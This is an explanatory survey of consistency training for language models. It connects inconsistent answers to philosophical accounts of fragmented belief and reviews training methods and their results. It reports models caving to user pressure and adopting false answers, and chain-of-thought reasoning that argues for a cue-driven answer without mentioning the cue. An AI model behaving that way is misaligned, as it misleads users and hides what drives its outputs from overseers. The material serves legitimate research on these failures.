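# Consistency training and fragmented belief in language models

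## Inconsistent answers and the idea of fragmented belief

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model give matching answers to equivalent questions, such as paraphrases, translations, or the same question with and without an irrelevant hint. The training penalises the model when these answers differ, or when its answers to logically related questions contradict each other. It usually does not use information about which answer is correct.

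Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, first plainly and then reworded, reformatted, translated or with added context. A model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network behind the American television series *Zoey 101* when asked plainly, but answered MTV when asked in another language. Added context changed the answer to a question about Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Pakistan.

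### How a model produces an answer

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a language model, in the strict sense, as a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Repeating this step produces a whole answer, so each prompt determines a probability distribution over possible answers. For example, the plain question about *Zoey 101* might give Nickelodeon a probability of 70% and MTV 20%, while the translated question might give them 35% and 50% (these numbers are invented).

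A program then turns the distribution into text, either by drawing tokens at random or by always taking the most probable one. Random draws can produce different answers to the same prompt. The larger problem is that answers can also change with the wording of a question, even without random draws. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with deterministic output on carefully checked paraphrases. In the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets received mixed grades, such as correct for one wording and incorrect for another.

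A model produces all its answer distributions from one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters further on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and training maximises the sum of log p(y | x) over the examples, where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own output, a reward function scores it, and training raises the expected score.

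Both objectives are sums in which each term contains a single input. *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a range of failures to this feature. In the paper's example, one user asks a model to confirm that the flavour enhancer MSG is harmful, and another asks it to confirm that MSG is safe. A model that agrees with both can earn a high reward twice, because each reply looks pleasant and reasonable by itself and no term compares the two.

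This means that related answers can contradict each other, though they don't have to. Because the parameters are shared, training on one wording often carries over to others. Pres and colleagues accept that broad enough training data could produce consistency as a by-product, but they doubt there will be enough data for that.

### Fragments of belief

If we say the model believes that *Zoey 101* was a Nickelodeon series, we mispredict its reply to the translated question, and if we say it doesn't, we mispredict its reply to the plain one. Philosophers met this difficulty in describing people's beliefs long before it arose with language models.

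In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gives an example from his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis could still act on them because they had broken into fragments. Each fragment was consistent, different fragments guided him in different situations, and he never reasoned from all three beliefs at once. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest. He kept neither fragment intact, since each contained an error.

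Robert Stalnaker developed the idea of fragmented belief in a 1984 passage that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes. On his account, a person can be in two stable belief states at once, without wavering between them, and each state shows in the person's behavior in a different kind of situation.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe fragmented belief with an "access table", which lists conditions that call for a response and the information available to the person under each one. For example, a man called Jack, given the name Beatrice Ogden, says at once that she lives in 23-H, but he cannot produce her name when given the apartment number. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. It would be wrong to call the witness unsure, since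 she shows no doubt in either setting. The table records which belief will guide which act, information that is lost if we say only that she believes both things.

Their later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), replaces the entries with credence functions, which assign a degree of confidence to each possibility. A single state of mind becomes a family of these functions, each tied to a condition of choice. This closely parallels a language model, where the prompt corresponds to the condition and the answer distribution corresponds to the credence function. The comparison does not require the model to resemble a brain, because Elga and Rayo meant their tables to be neutral about the underlying mechanism.

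A model's belief here means whatever state leads it to treat a claim as true when it answers, infers or acts. This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Shanahan would still advise caution with the word, since he ties belief to behaviour and finds it misleading to ascribe beliefs to a bare model that only maps text to probabilities. Fragmented belief is a body of belief split into parts that different cues bring into use, so that the parts can contradict one another.

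The idea of fragmented belief is useful only where a few cues, such as the language of the question or whether the user gives an opinion, sort many answers into groups. A table with a separate row for every possible prompt would fit any model and explain nothing. Even then, the information behind the answers may not be stored in separate fragments. Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks fragmentation models are promising, calls that picture a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes a rival explanation in which access is limited by how a system processes its information, and the belief state need not be divided at all. Its example, borrowed from Stalnaker, is a machine in which one component detects whether a first number is odd or even and another does the same for a second number. The components don't contradict each other, and together they carry enough information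 to settle whether the sum is odd, but the machine cannot report this until someone adds a part that combines their outputs.

### Four causes of inconsistent answers

The same pair of clashing answers can therefore come from quite different conditions inside a model, and they call for different repairs.

**Conflicting associations.** Like the witness, a model may have two strong associations that different cues bring into play. Some of its training text might link *Zoey 101* to Nickelodeon and some to MTV. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that when the answer changed, the model's internal state just before answering had also shifted toward facts associated with the competing answer. However, they picked these cases after seeing the errors, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. A remedy would have to weaken the false association, or revise both as Lewis did, along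 with whatever the model infers from them. If training changes only the reply to the translated question, the link to MTV may survive and affect other responses.

**An association that some cues fail to reach.** Like Jack, the model holds only the right association, but some wordings don't bring it up. The remedy is to connect more cues to that association, and the model has nothing to unlearn. Faghih and colleagues believe that much inconsistency is of this kind. They find that models answer a much larger share of questions correctly in at least one wording than in every wording. Some models answered about 30% more of the questions correctly in at least one wording than in the original. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess correctly when it has no options to choose from, so even one correct answer is good evidence of knowledge.

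That argument is weaker than it looks when only a few answers are plausible. Suppose a model has narrowed the network down to Nickelodeon or MTV but has no further information, so each new wording is equally likely to produce either answer. Over eight independent wordings, it would be right at least once more than 99% of the time and right every time in fewer than 1% of cases. The gap would be enormous even though the model does not know which network is correct. Such a model lacks evidence, so a remedy must supply the fact from outside or teach the model to say that it does not know. Making the eight answers agree would only make the model repeat the same guess.

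**Knowledge overridden by pressure to agree.** Training on human approval can make a model tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested this with facts that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user pressed a false answer on the model for up to four turns, starting with a flat contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small open model, adopted the false answer for 300 of 313 facts. In a follow-up on 46 such cases, it answered 16 correctly with the whole conversation still in front of it, and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced the conversation, so it had not lost most of these facts. A remedy should reduce the influence of the user's opinion on the reply and leave the model's knowledge of the fact unchanged.

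Pressure may not fully explain even this case. In a related comparison, also of 46 cases, Dutta and colleagues deleted all the pressure but kept the opening exchange, in which the model had answered correctly. The model still got only 23 right. The pattern also varies between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted the false answer for 62 of 67 facts, yet gave the right one in all 62 cases when asked again in the same conversation. Pressure may also be one instance of a broader sensitivity to the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a comparison of 31 models, found that the phrasing of a question, and even unrelated prose in the prompt, can change how far a model relies on memorised knowledge over claims in its context. Dutta and colleagues warn that a reply under given conditions does not identify an internal representation of the fact.

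### Consistency, accuracy and integration

A model is consistent when its answers to equivalent or related questions agree with each other, and accurate when its answers agree with the facts. Integration is a stronger condition, in which the model uses one body of information across many contexts, including contexts outside the training, and in inference and action as well as in direct replies. The opposite outcome is output smoothing, in which the model's answers come to agree on the kinds of prompt used in training but the underlying information remains divided.

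The invented cases below are all about *Zoey 101*. The follow-up question is to name another series from the same network. *SpongeBob SquarePants* is a Nickelodeon series, and *Beavis and Butt-Head* is an MTV series.

| Plain question | Translated question | Follow-up | Consistent direct answers? | Accurate direct answers? | Sign of integration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickelodeon | MTV | Changes with the language | No | In one language | No |
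| Nickelodeon | Nickelodeon | *Beavis and Butt-Head* | Yes | Yes | No |
| MTV | MTV | *SpongeBob SquarePants* | Yes | No | No |
| MTV | MTV | *Beavis and Butt-Head* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nickelodeon | Nickelodeon | *SpongeBob SquarePants* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model's beliefs can thus be thoroughly integrated and still wrong. A model can also answer both direct questions correctly and consistently while a contrary association still guides its inferences, which an ordinary quiz would never reveal. One follow-up question is weak evidence, so a serious test of integration needs to check many uses of a belief that the training did not cover.

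In real data too, a model's overall accuracy can stay the same while rewording changes which questions it gets right. Faghih and colleagues tested the small model Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 16.9% on the original wordings and 16.9% again when they took the most frequent grade across each question's paraphrases. The two grades differed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

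### How inconsistent models are

Estimates of inconsistency depend heavily on what counts as a disagreement. Faghih and colleagues graded factual replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement, and a right answer and an "I don't know" count as disagreement. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on about 30% of the sets of paraphrased questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

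The spread is wider for opinions. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's passages on controversies. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other asks why it believes that they are a necessary part of development. A second model judges whether the two replies take the same stance, and these judgments are combined into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more consistent. Scores ranged from 7, for a version of GLM-4.5-Air that had only been pretrained, to 69 for Claude Haiku 3.5. GPT-5 scored 26.

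Refusing both prompts counts as full agreement, which raises the scores of cautious models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, which refused about 30% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 while refusing less than 7% of the time, so refusals can't explain the whole difference in scores. The judging model also compresses the scale. It gave 82 to a set of matching replies that people rated at 99.

A low consistency score is poor evidence of divided belief. A model that argues whichever side the prompt names may be treating the request as a writing exercise. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, also argue that differing moral responses are sometimes justified, if the reasons are recognisable and visible. Inconsistent answers to factual questions are much harder to defend in this way.

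### Training for agreement and voting on an answer

The term "self-consistency" has two meanings. Pres and colleagues use it for a property that training should give a model. It is also the name of an older decoding method, in which a program samples several answers to one prompt, usually with written reasoning, and outputs the most frequent. This method does not change the model's parameters. It makes the final answer to one prompt less random, so if the model's answer distribution for the translated question favours MTV, taking more samples only makes the method more likely to output MTV.

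Faghih and colleagues found that taking the majority result across paraphrases of SimpleQA questions did not improve accuracy for GPT-4.1, which stayed at 38% correct, or GPT-4o, which fell from about 20% to 16%. Asking models to paraphrase the question themselves before answering worked better, raising the number of correct answers for six of seven models. But it could also produce many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9% to 12% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined to answer far less often.

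Consistency training instead changes the model's parameters, using an objective that can score several answers together. After training, the model's answer to one prompt should already agree with the answers it would have given to related prompts.

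## Penalising different answers to a reworded question

Two wordings of one question are the simplest case of equivalent questions. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built an early test of whether models give the same answer to both wordings, then tried to train them to do so. They studied models such as BERT, which predate chatbots and fill in a missing word. A consistent model should name the same television network whether the sentence begins "Homeland premiered on" or "Homeland originally aired on".

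Their test set, ParaRel, contains 328 sentence patterns of this sort, covering 38 relations such as the one between a programme and its network. Two patterns counted as consistent if the model gave the same answer to both, whether right or wrong. The best model, BERT-large, was consistent on 61.1% of pairs. It was correct 48.1% of the time in a standard wording, but correct in every wording only 29.5% of the time. These figures are generous because the models only had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation.

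Elazar and colleagues then trained a smaller version of BERT further, using three of the relations. One part of the objective penalised differences between the model's answer distributions for each pair of patterns. The other part was BERT's ordinary task of filling in missing words. On 25 relations not used in training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. However, training on the ordinary task alone raised consistency to 60.9%, so nearly half of the improvement came from practice with the patterns.

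Training with only the penalty, without the ordinary task, raised consistency to 80.8% but lowered accuracy to 16.9%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have been perfectly consistent and right 24.4% of the time.

### The general objective

Pres and colleagues treat this kind of penalty as one case of a general objective. Its core is a function φ (phi), which scores a set of prompts together with the model's answers to them. Two relations define it. R is a relation between the prompts, S is a relation between the answers, and the rule is that S must hold whenever R does:

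φ = −1 if R holds and S fails

φ = 0 otherwise

For paraphrases, R holds when two prompts ask the same question, and S holds when their answers are the same. Prompts that ask different questions incur no penalty, whatever their answers. The goal is invariance, meaning that f(g(x)) = f(x) for every prompt x, where f is the model and g is a rewording. Other choices of R and S give other goals, such as answers that respect logical implication.

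Suppose a model is shown a chest X-ray and answers "Yes" with probability 80% when asked "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (air trapped around a lung), but with probability 40% when asked "Does this show a pneumothorax?" If we draw one answer to each wording at random, the two answers differ 56% of the time, so the average value of φ, written E[φ], is −0.56.

Pres and colleagues give three ways of combining φ with an ordinary training objective, L(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The strictest is a hard constraint:

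maximise L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0

Since φ is never positive, its average can be zero only if the model never contradicts itself on the related prompts. Gradient-based training, which improves a model by many small adjustments, cannot easily enforce such a rule. Programs therefore usually discard answers that break the rule when the model is in use, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

A penalty is more forgiving:

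maximise L(θ) + λE[φ]

The number λ (lambda) sets how much ordinary performance can be lost to increase agreement. Reinforcement learning can optimise this version directly by sampling an answer to each wording and giving a reward of 0 if the answers match and −1 if they don't.

The third version, posterior regularization, first looks for the consistent way of answering that lies closest to the model's present behaviour, and then pulls the model toward it:

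maximise L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the model's way of answering and q ranges over all the consistent ways. The paper prints a plus sign before the KL term, but its explanation requires a minus. Researchers usually approximate this by sampling answers, keeping the ones that agree, and fine-tuning the model on those. In the X-ray example, 44% of sampled pairs would agree, and 73% of the agreeing pairs would be "Yes". Fine-tuning on them would move the answers to both wordings toward 73% "Yes". A second round would move both toward 88%, although it would add no information about the X-ray.

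### The KL penalty and the constant answer

The penalty that Elazar and colleagues used compares whole answer distributions, so it needs no sampling. It rests on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. In the X-ray example, p gives 80% to "Yes" and 20% to "No", and q gives 40% and 60%. Then

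D(p ‖ q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.335

D(q ‖ p) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.382

The two directions give different values. The symmetric KL loss combines them, so neither wording serves as the standard for the other. Some researchers add the values and others average them. The average here is about 0.36.

The table compares this pair of answers with three others. Its last column gives an accuracy loss, −ln p(y) − ln q(y), when the correct answer y is "Yes".

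| "Yes" in first wording | "Yes" in second wording | Symmetric KL loss | Sampled answers differ | Accuracy loss if "Yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.36 | 56% | 1.14 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 48% | 1.02 |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 2% | 9.21 |

The symmetric KL loss is zero whenever the two distributions are identical, so a shared 60–40 split minimises it just as a confident right or wrong answer does. A reward for matching samples penalises the 60–40 split, because two random draws from that distribution often differ, and reaches its maximum only when the model is certain of one answer. This reward therefore pushes the model toward confidence as well as agreement, but neither objective uses any information about which answer is correct.

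The trouble grows when the training covers many questions. A model that says "Yes" to every question about every X-ray has a KL loss of zero on all of them. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that training can really end up there. They worked with MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images. For one image it answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a nearly certain "Yes", but for "Is pleural fluid present?" it leaned toward "No", giving "Yes" only about 35%. (A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.)

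When trained with the symmetric KL loss alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, regardless of the image. This happened within the first pass through the training data, and accuracy dropped to chance.

They prevented the collapse by adding the accuracy loss from the table, with equal weight. A model that always favours "Yes" has a very low accuracy loss when "Yes" is correct, but a very high one when "No" is correct. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 99% every time and the two answers are equally often correct, its average accuracy loss is about 4.6. A model that always gives each answer 50% would have a lower loss, about 1.4.

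With the combined loss, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model on 500 pairs of paraphrases and tested it on 158 other questions. The share of questions on which rewording flipped the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions, which could easily be chance. On a second collection of X-rays, from Spain, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

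The main comparison does not include a model trained on the accuracy loss alone. That loss already teaches the correct answer in both wordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the consistency term. The BERT experiment did include a similar comparison, and the ordinary objective accounted for much of the gain.

### Choosing the target

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the collapse a fundamental limitation of consistency objectives without supervision. The symmetric loss does need a target to prevent collapse, but it can be any target that varies from question to question, whether or not it is the correct answer. Researchers have taken targets from labels (correct answers supplied by people or a dataset), from a stronger model, and from the model's own answers.

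Labels are the most direct choice. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but tend to make other models answer wrongly. They then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on such rewordings of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions with known answers. They tested it on new paraphrases written by several models. On DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, but the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%.

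Of the questions the model had answered correctly in only some wordings, the training led it to answer some correctly in every wording and others incorrectly in every wording. Some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the model lost little real knowledge. The same pattern appeared on PopQA, a question set not used in the training, but the gain was smaller, with the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rising from 6.1% to 10.6%.

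A stronger model can supply the target where labels are scarce. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used GPT-4 to prepare training data for two smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-4 rewrites a question in four ways, answers each version, and shortens its answers to a word or two. Then, for each version, it picks the answer that seems most correct from these short answers and the dataset's original answer. The target therefore still depends partly on labels.

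Raj and colleagues measured consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, using a second model to judge whether one answer implied another. With data from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they raised Llama 3's score from 0.216 to 0.531 by fine-tuning all of its parameters, but the score reached 0.501 without the Chain of Guidance data. That data made a larger relative difference when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and takes less compute. The score then rose to 0.236 without the data and to 0.270 with it.

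The strength of the teacher also mattered. When Llama 3 8B generated the data for its own LoRA training, the score reached only 0.225, lower than without Chain of Guidance.

More consistent answers could still be wrong, so Raj and colleagues had people grade Llama 2's replies. Accuracy was 49.9% for the original model, 52.3% after ordinary LoRA training and 53.1% with Chain of Guidance. The share of answer pairs in which both answers were right was 32.6%, 32.5% and 34.7% respectively. In one example, the original model said that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, but gave July when asked at what point the Earth is nearest to the Sun. The fine-tuned model said January both times. The overall gains in accuracy were modest, and the fine-tuned models became clearly worse at GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

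The easiest target to obtain is agreement among the model's own answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency*, by Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), describes a method called F2C that uses no labels. The model answers a multiple-choice question in several prompt formats. If it gives the same answer in more than half of them, that answer becomes the target for every format. Otherwise, the training skips the question. A second loss term averages the distributions from the formats in which the model gave the majority answer most confidently, and pulls the other formats' distributions toward that average.

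An older method, swarm distillation, pulls the model's answers in every format toward their average. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 60% in four formats and only 10% in a fifth. The average is 50%, so one confident outlier turns a weak preference for A into no preference at all. Under F2C, A wins the vote four to one, so training raises its probability in every format.

Hejabi and colleagues compared F2C with swarm distillation on 11 datasets, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen formats give the same answer, and accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. F2C raised average agreement from 66.9% to 78.5% and the average F1 score from 47.5 to 56.5. Swarm distillation slightly lowered agreement and raised the F1 score by only 1.4 points. Most of F2C's improvement came from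 voting, since F2C without its second term gained about as much agreement and nearly as much accuracy.

The improvement also extended to new formats and, in most cases, to new datasets. On four datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained models with some of the formats and tested them with the rest, and both agreement and accuracy improved. When they tested models on datasets other than the one used in training, agreement rose in 64 of the 80 combinations and the F1 score rose in 74.

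This success depends on the majority usually being right. On three datasets where the original model did badly, agreement rose but accuracy either fell or hardly changed. In one of them, WiC, the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Agreement on WiC rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The model can collapse when reinforcement learning rewards majority agreement.

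Hejabi and colleagues tested F2C only on tasks with a fixed list of answers. Its gains may not carry over to free-form recall, where majority voting did not help GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o in tests by Faghih and colleagues.

### Training against distracting context

Training can also use the model's own answer as a target when the question stays the same and the surrounding text changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context, such as a report that other AI agents had given a different answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so perfect agreement between repeated answers to one prompt did not reliably predict how the model would answer in other settings.

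Their remedy, structure-aware training, begins with 100 facts that another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had not learned. They fine-tuned the model on many paraphrased questions about these facts, with the correct answers, and then made two copies of it, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives only the question. The student receives the question after some related or irrelevant text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's answer distribution and the student's. Because the teacher is fixed, the student cannot lower the loss by drifting toward the same answer for every question.

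Xu and colleagues compared the student with two models that had learned the facts only from extra training examples, and tested all three under misleading pressure from supposed peers and supposedly credible sources.

| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Average accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
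| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The paper describes this as a cut of roughly 30% in brittleness. The figure makes most sense as a difference in percentage points, because the structure-aware model's accuracy under pressure is 27 points higher than one comparison model's and 30 points higher than the other's. When the pressure is applied, the model trained on supporting evidence loses 52.0 points of accuracy and the structure-aware model loses 32.4, which is 38% less.

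This is encouraging because the training contexts were only related or irrelevant, while the test contexts were designed to mislead. But a model scores well on these tests by keeping its answer, so a high score could reflect either a firm grasp of the fact or a habit of ignoring whatever comes before the question. Xu and colleagues warn that the method could make a model hold on to false information despite evidence that should correct it.

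### Deciding which questions are equivalent

All of these methods need a person or program to decide which questions should have the same answer. A method that wrongly matches two questions can penalise a model for answering both correctly. For example, the questions of when *The Simpsons* first appeared on television as a short cartoon within another show and when it first appeared as a half-hour programme of its own have different answers, April 1987 and December 1989. Raj and colleagues took some of their data from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that contains near-identical pairs like this one.

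Suppose a program wrongly labels the questions about these two dates as paraphrases. A model that gives 95% to the correct date and 5% to the other for each question would have a symmetric KL loss of 2.65, more than seven times the loss in the X-ray example. A model that gave the same date both times would have no loss, so the training would put the most pressure on the model that correctly distinguished the questions.

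Elazar and colleagues had experts write and revise the patterns, and graduate students who checked a sample agreed with the experts on 95.5% of the supposed paraphrases. The patterns only had to be what they call quasi-paraphrases, which need not be strictly logically equivalent. When measuring consistency, they also left out relations with several correct answers, since a model that names Albania once and Bulgaria once as a neighbour of Greece has made no mistake. But they still treated "was born in" and "is native to" as equivalent in one group of patterns, although a person can be native to one country and born in another.

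Programs can label far more pairs, but they have similar difficulties. In one part of their study, Sadanandan and Behzadan treated two questions as equivalent if a medical language model gave them a similarity score above 0.95. In another part, they paired "Is there evidence of mass?" with "Can you see a tumor?" as formal and casual versions of one question. A mass on an X-ray need not be a tumour, so a careful radiologist could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

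Questions about ruling something out are harder still. On a clear X-ray of healthy lungs, the right answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "No" and to "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" is "Yes". On a blurred X-ray, the right answer to the second question may be "No" even if the radiologist sees no sign of one. A rule that the two answers must match would therefore fail on some images, and so would a rule that they must be opposite.

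Yu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether paraphrases kept the original meaning. It accepted only 64.7% of the paraphrases that an untrained small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote for questions from TruthfulQA. It accepted 98.7% of those by Qwen3-8B, but these stayed much closer to the original wording. This trade-off is a general problem for the method, because paraphrases that depart further from the original give the model more practice with new wordings but are more likely to change the question.

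Paraphrases chosen by hand as examples can also change a question's meaning. The instructions that Raj and colleagues gave GPT-4 include a question that asks whether someone wanted to go to the store but was too busy. The example paraphrase asks whether the person still wanted to go although they were busy. It assumes that the person was busy, which is part of what the original question asks.

Sometimes the right answer to the same question depends on who is asking. Pres and colleagues propose that a model should treat users from the same group alike, and that its answers should differ between groups whose principles call for different behaviour. Users should state which group's values apply, and the model should not infer them from characteristics such as race or gender. The same approach can cover a user who asks for a short answer instead of a detailed one. Translation raises a related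 problem, since some questions properly have different answers in different cultures.

The general objective can express all these exceptions, because R can include the user's group or any other relevant condition. But someone still has to say which conditions are relevant, and for contested questions this may be as hard as deciding on the answer.

### Practical objections

With consistency training, developers no longer have to specify the right answer to each question, but they do have to specify which questions belong together and what counts as agreement. Pres and colleagues accept that this moves the difficulty, but argue that it also reduces it. Checking whether two answers agree, or proposing a related question, is usually much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Current language models can do much of this work, and the training only has to select among behaviours the model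 can already produce.

This reply is persuasive for comparing short answers, since a program can often tell that "Nickelodeon" and "MTV" differ without knowing which is right. It is less persuasive for deciding whether two questions are equivalent, which can require expert knowledge, as in the example of the mass and the tumour. And although agreement is easy to check, the check doesn't help in choosing between the two answers.

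A model could also become consistent in a useless way, by giving replies so vague or overcautious that they never contradict each other. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues suggest either combining the consistency objective with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The experiments on BERT and MedGemma support the first suggestion, since in both cases a second objective prevented a severe loss of accuracy.

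Consistency may also do harm where sensitivity to context is useful. Pres and colleagues consider the extent of the harm an open empirical question, and think some loss of accuracy could be worth accepting for a model whose behaviour people can predict and check. The evidence so far is mixed, since Chain of Guidance harmed performance on school mathematics while structure-aware training left it almost unchanged. The benefits can also be narrow. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned their more consistent BERT for reading comprehension and found that it handled reworded questions no better than the original model.

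A final reason for doubt is that researchers have often built useful regularities into their models by hand, only for more general models with more data to overtake them. Consistency training might be another such effort. Pres and colleagues answer that their method constrains only a model's behaviour and leaves its architecture as general as before.

Larger models have become more consistent, but GPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, still had the problem. Yu and colleagues took questions from SimpleQuestions that each model had answered correctly and reworded them with their trained paraphraser. After a single rewording, the small Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly 40.1% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9.9% of the time. When each question was reworded five ways, Qwen2.5-3B answered at least one version wrongly for 86.7% of its questions, and GPT-5 did so for 26.0% of its questions.

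## Training a model to answer as if a biasing cue were absent

A user who adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question gives the model no evidence about the answer. The model should therefore give the same answer to the question with the remark (the wrapped prompt) as to the question without it (the clean prompt), but often it doesn't. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. When the remark sways a model toward B, its chain of thought usually argues for B without mentioning the remark.

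Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) call this "biased reasoning" in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. In one example without a biasing cue, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills make nutrients less available, which supported option A. When a cue pointed to B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients.

Their remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), fine-tunes a model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt as it gave to the clean one. Researchers still use the procedure and its test questions, though GPT-3.5 is long outdated. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) extended BCT to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

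### The procedure

In one of the training questions, Jane thought today was 11 March 2002, but it is actually 12 March. The task is to pick the date one week ago. Option D is 5 March 2002 and option E is 6 March 2002. BCT handles the question in three steps.

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its response. Here the model noted that today is a day later than Jane thought, subtracted seven days and chose D.
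2. Pick an option at random and add a cue toward it. The random choice was E, so the wrapped prompt includes the remark "If you ask me, my answer would be E."
3. Fine-tune the model on the wrapped prompt paired with the saved response, so that it learns to reason its way to D despite the remark.

In symbols, let x be the clean prompt, x′ the wrapped prompt, p₀ the original model and p the model in training. The saved response y is a random draw from p₀(· | x), and training minimises −log p(y | x′). Averaged over many draws, this loss equals

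H(p₀(· | x)) + D(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′))

The first term is the entropy of the original model's responses, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from the original model's clean distribution to the new model's wrapped one. The loss is therefore lowest when the new model responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as the original model responded to the clean one, with the same uncertainty. Because p₀ is fixed, this loss does not encourage the collapse seen in MedGemma.

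This training doesn't require correct answers, because the target is the model's own response. If that response is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error on the wrapped prompt. Training can also worsen the original model's faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training amplified sycophancy.

The cue points to a random option because the model might learn to avoid whatever the user suggested if the cue were always wrong. GPT-3.5 answered most of the training questions correctly, so its saved response would rarely match a cue that was always wrong. A cue that picks one of four options at random matches the saved response a quarter of the time, however accurate the model is. With random cues, the developer also doesn't need to know which options are wrong.

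*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) applies a similar principle to reinforcement learning, using cues that support correct and incorrect answers equally often. After this training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, was more robust to misleading cues and still performed well when a cue supported the correct answer.

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses might make it less suggestible even if the training prompts contain no cues. To measure this, Chua and colleagues trained a second copy of GPT-3.5, which they call the self-training control, on the same amount of text but with clean prompts paired with clean responses. If the BCT model resists cues better than the control, the difference should come from the cues in its training prompts.

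### Results on nine biases

The training questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from OpenBookQA and ARC, two sets of science questions. Chua and colleagues made 10,000 training pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own replies to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

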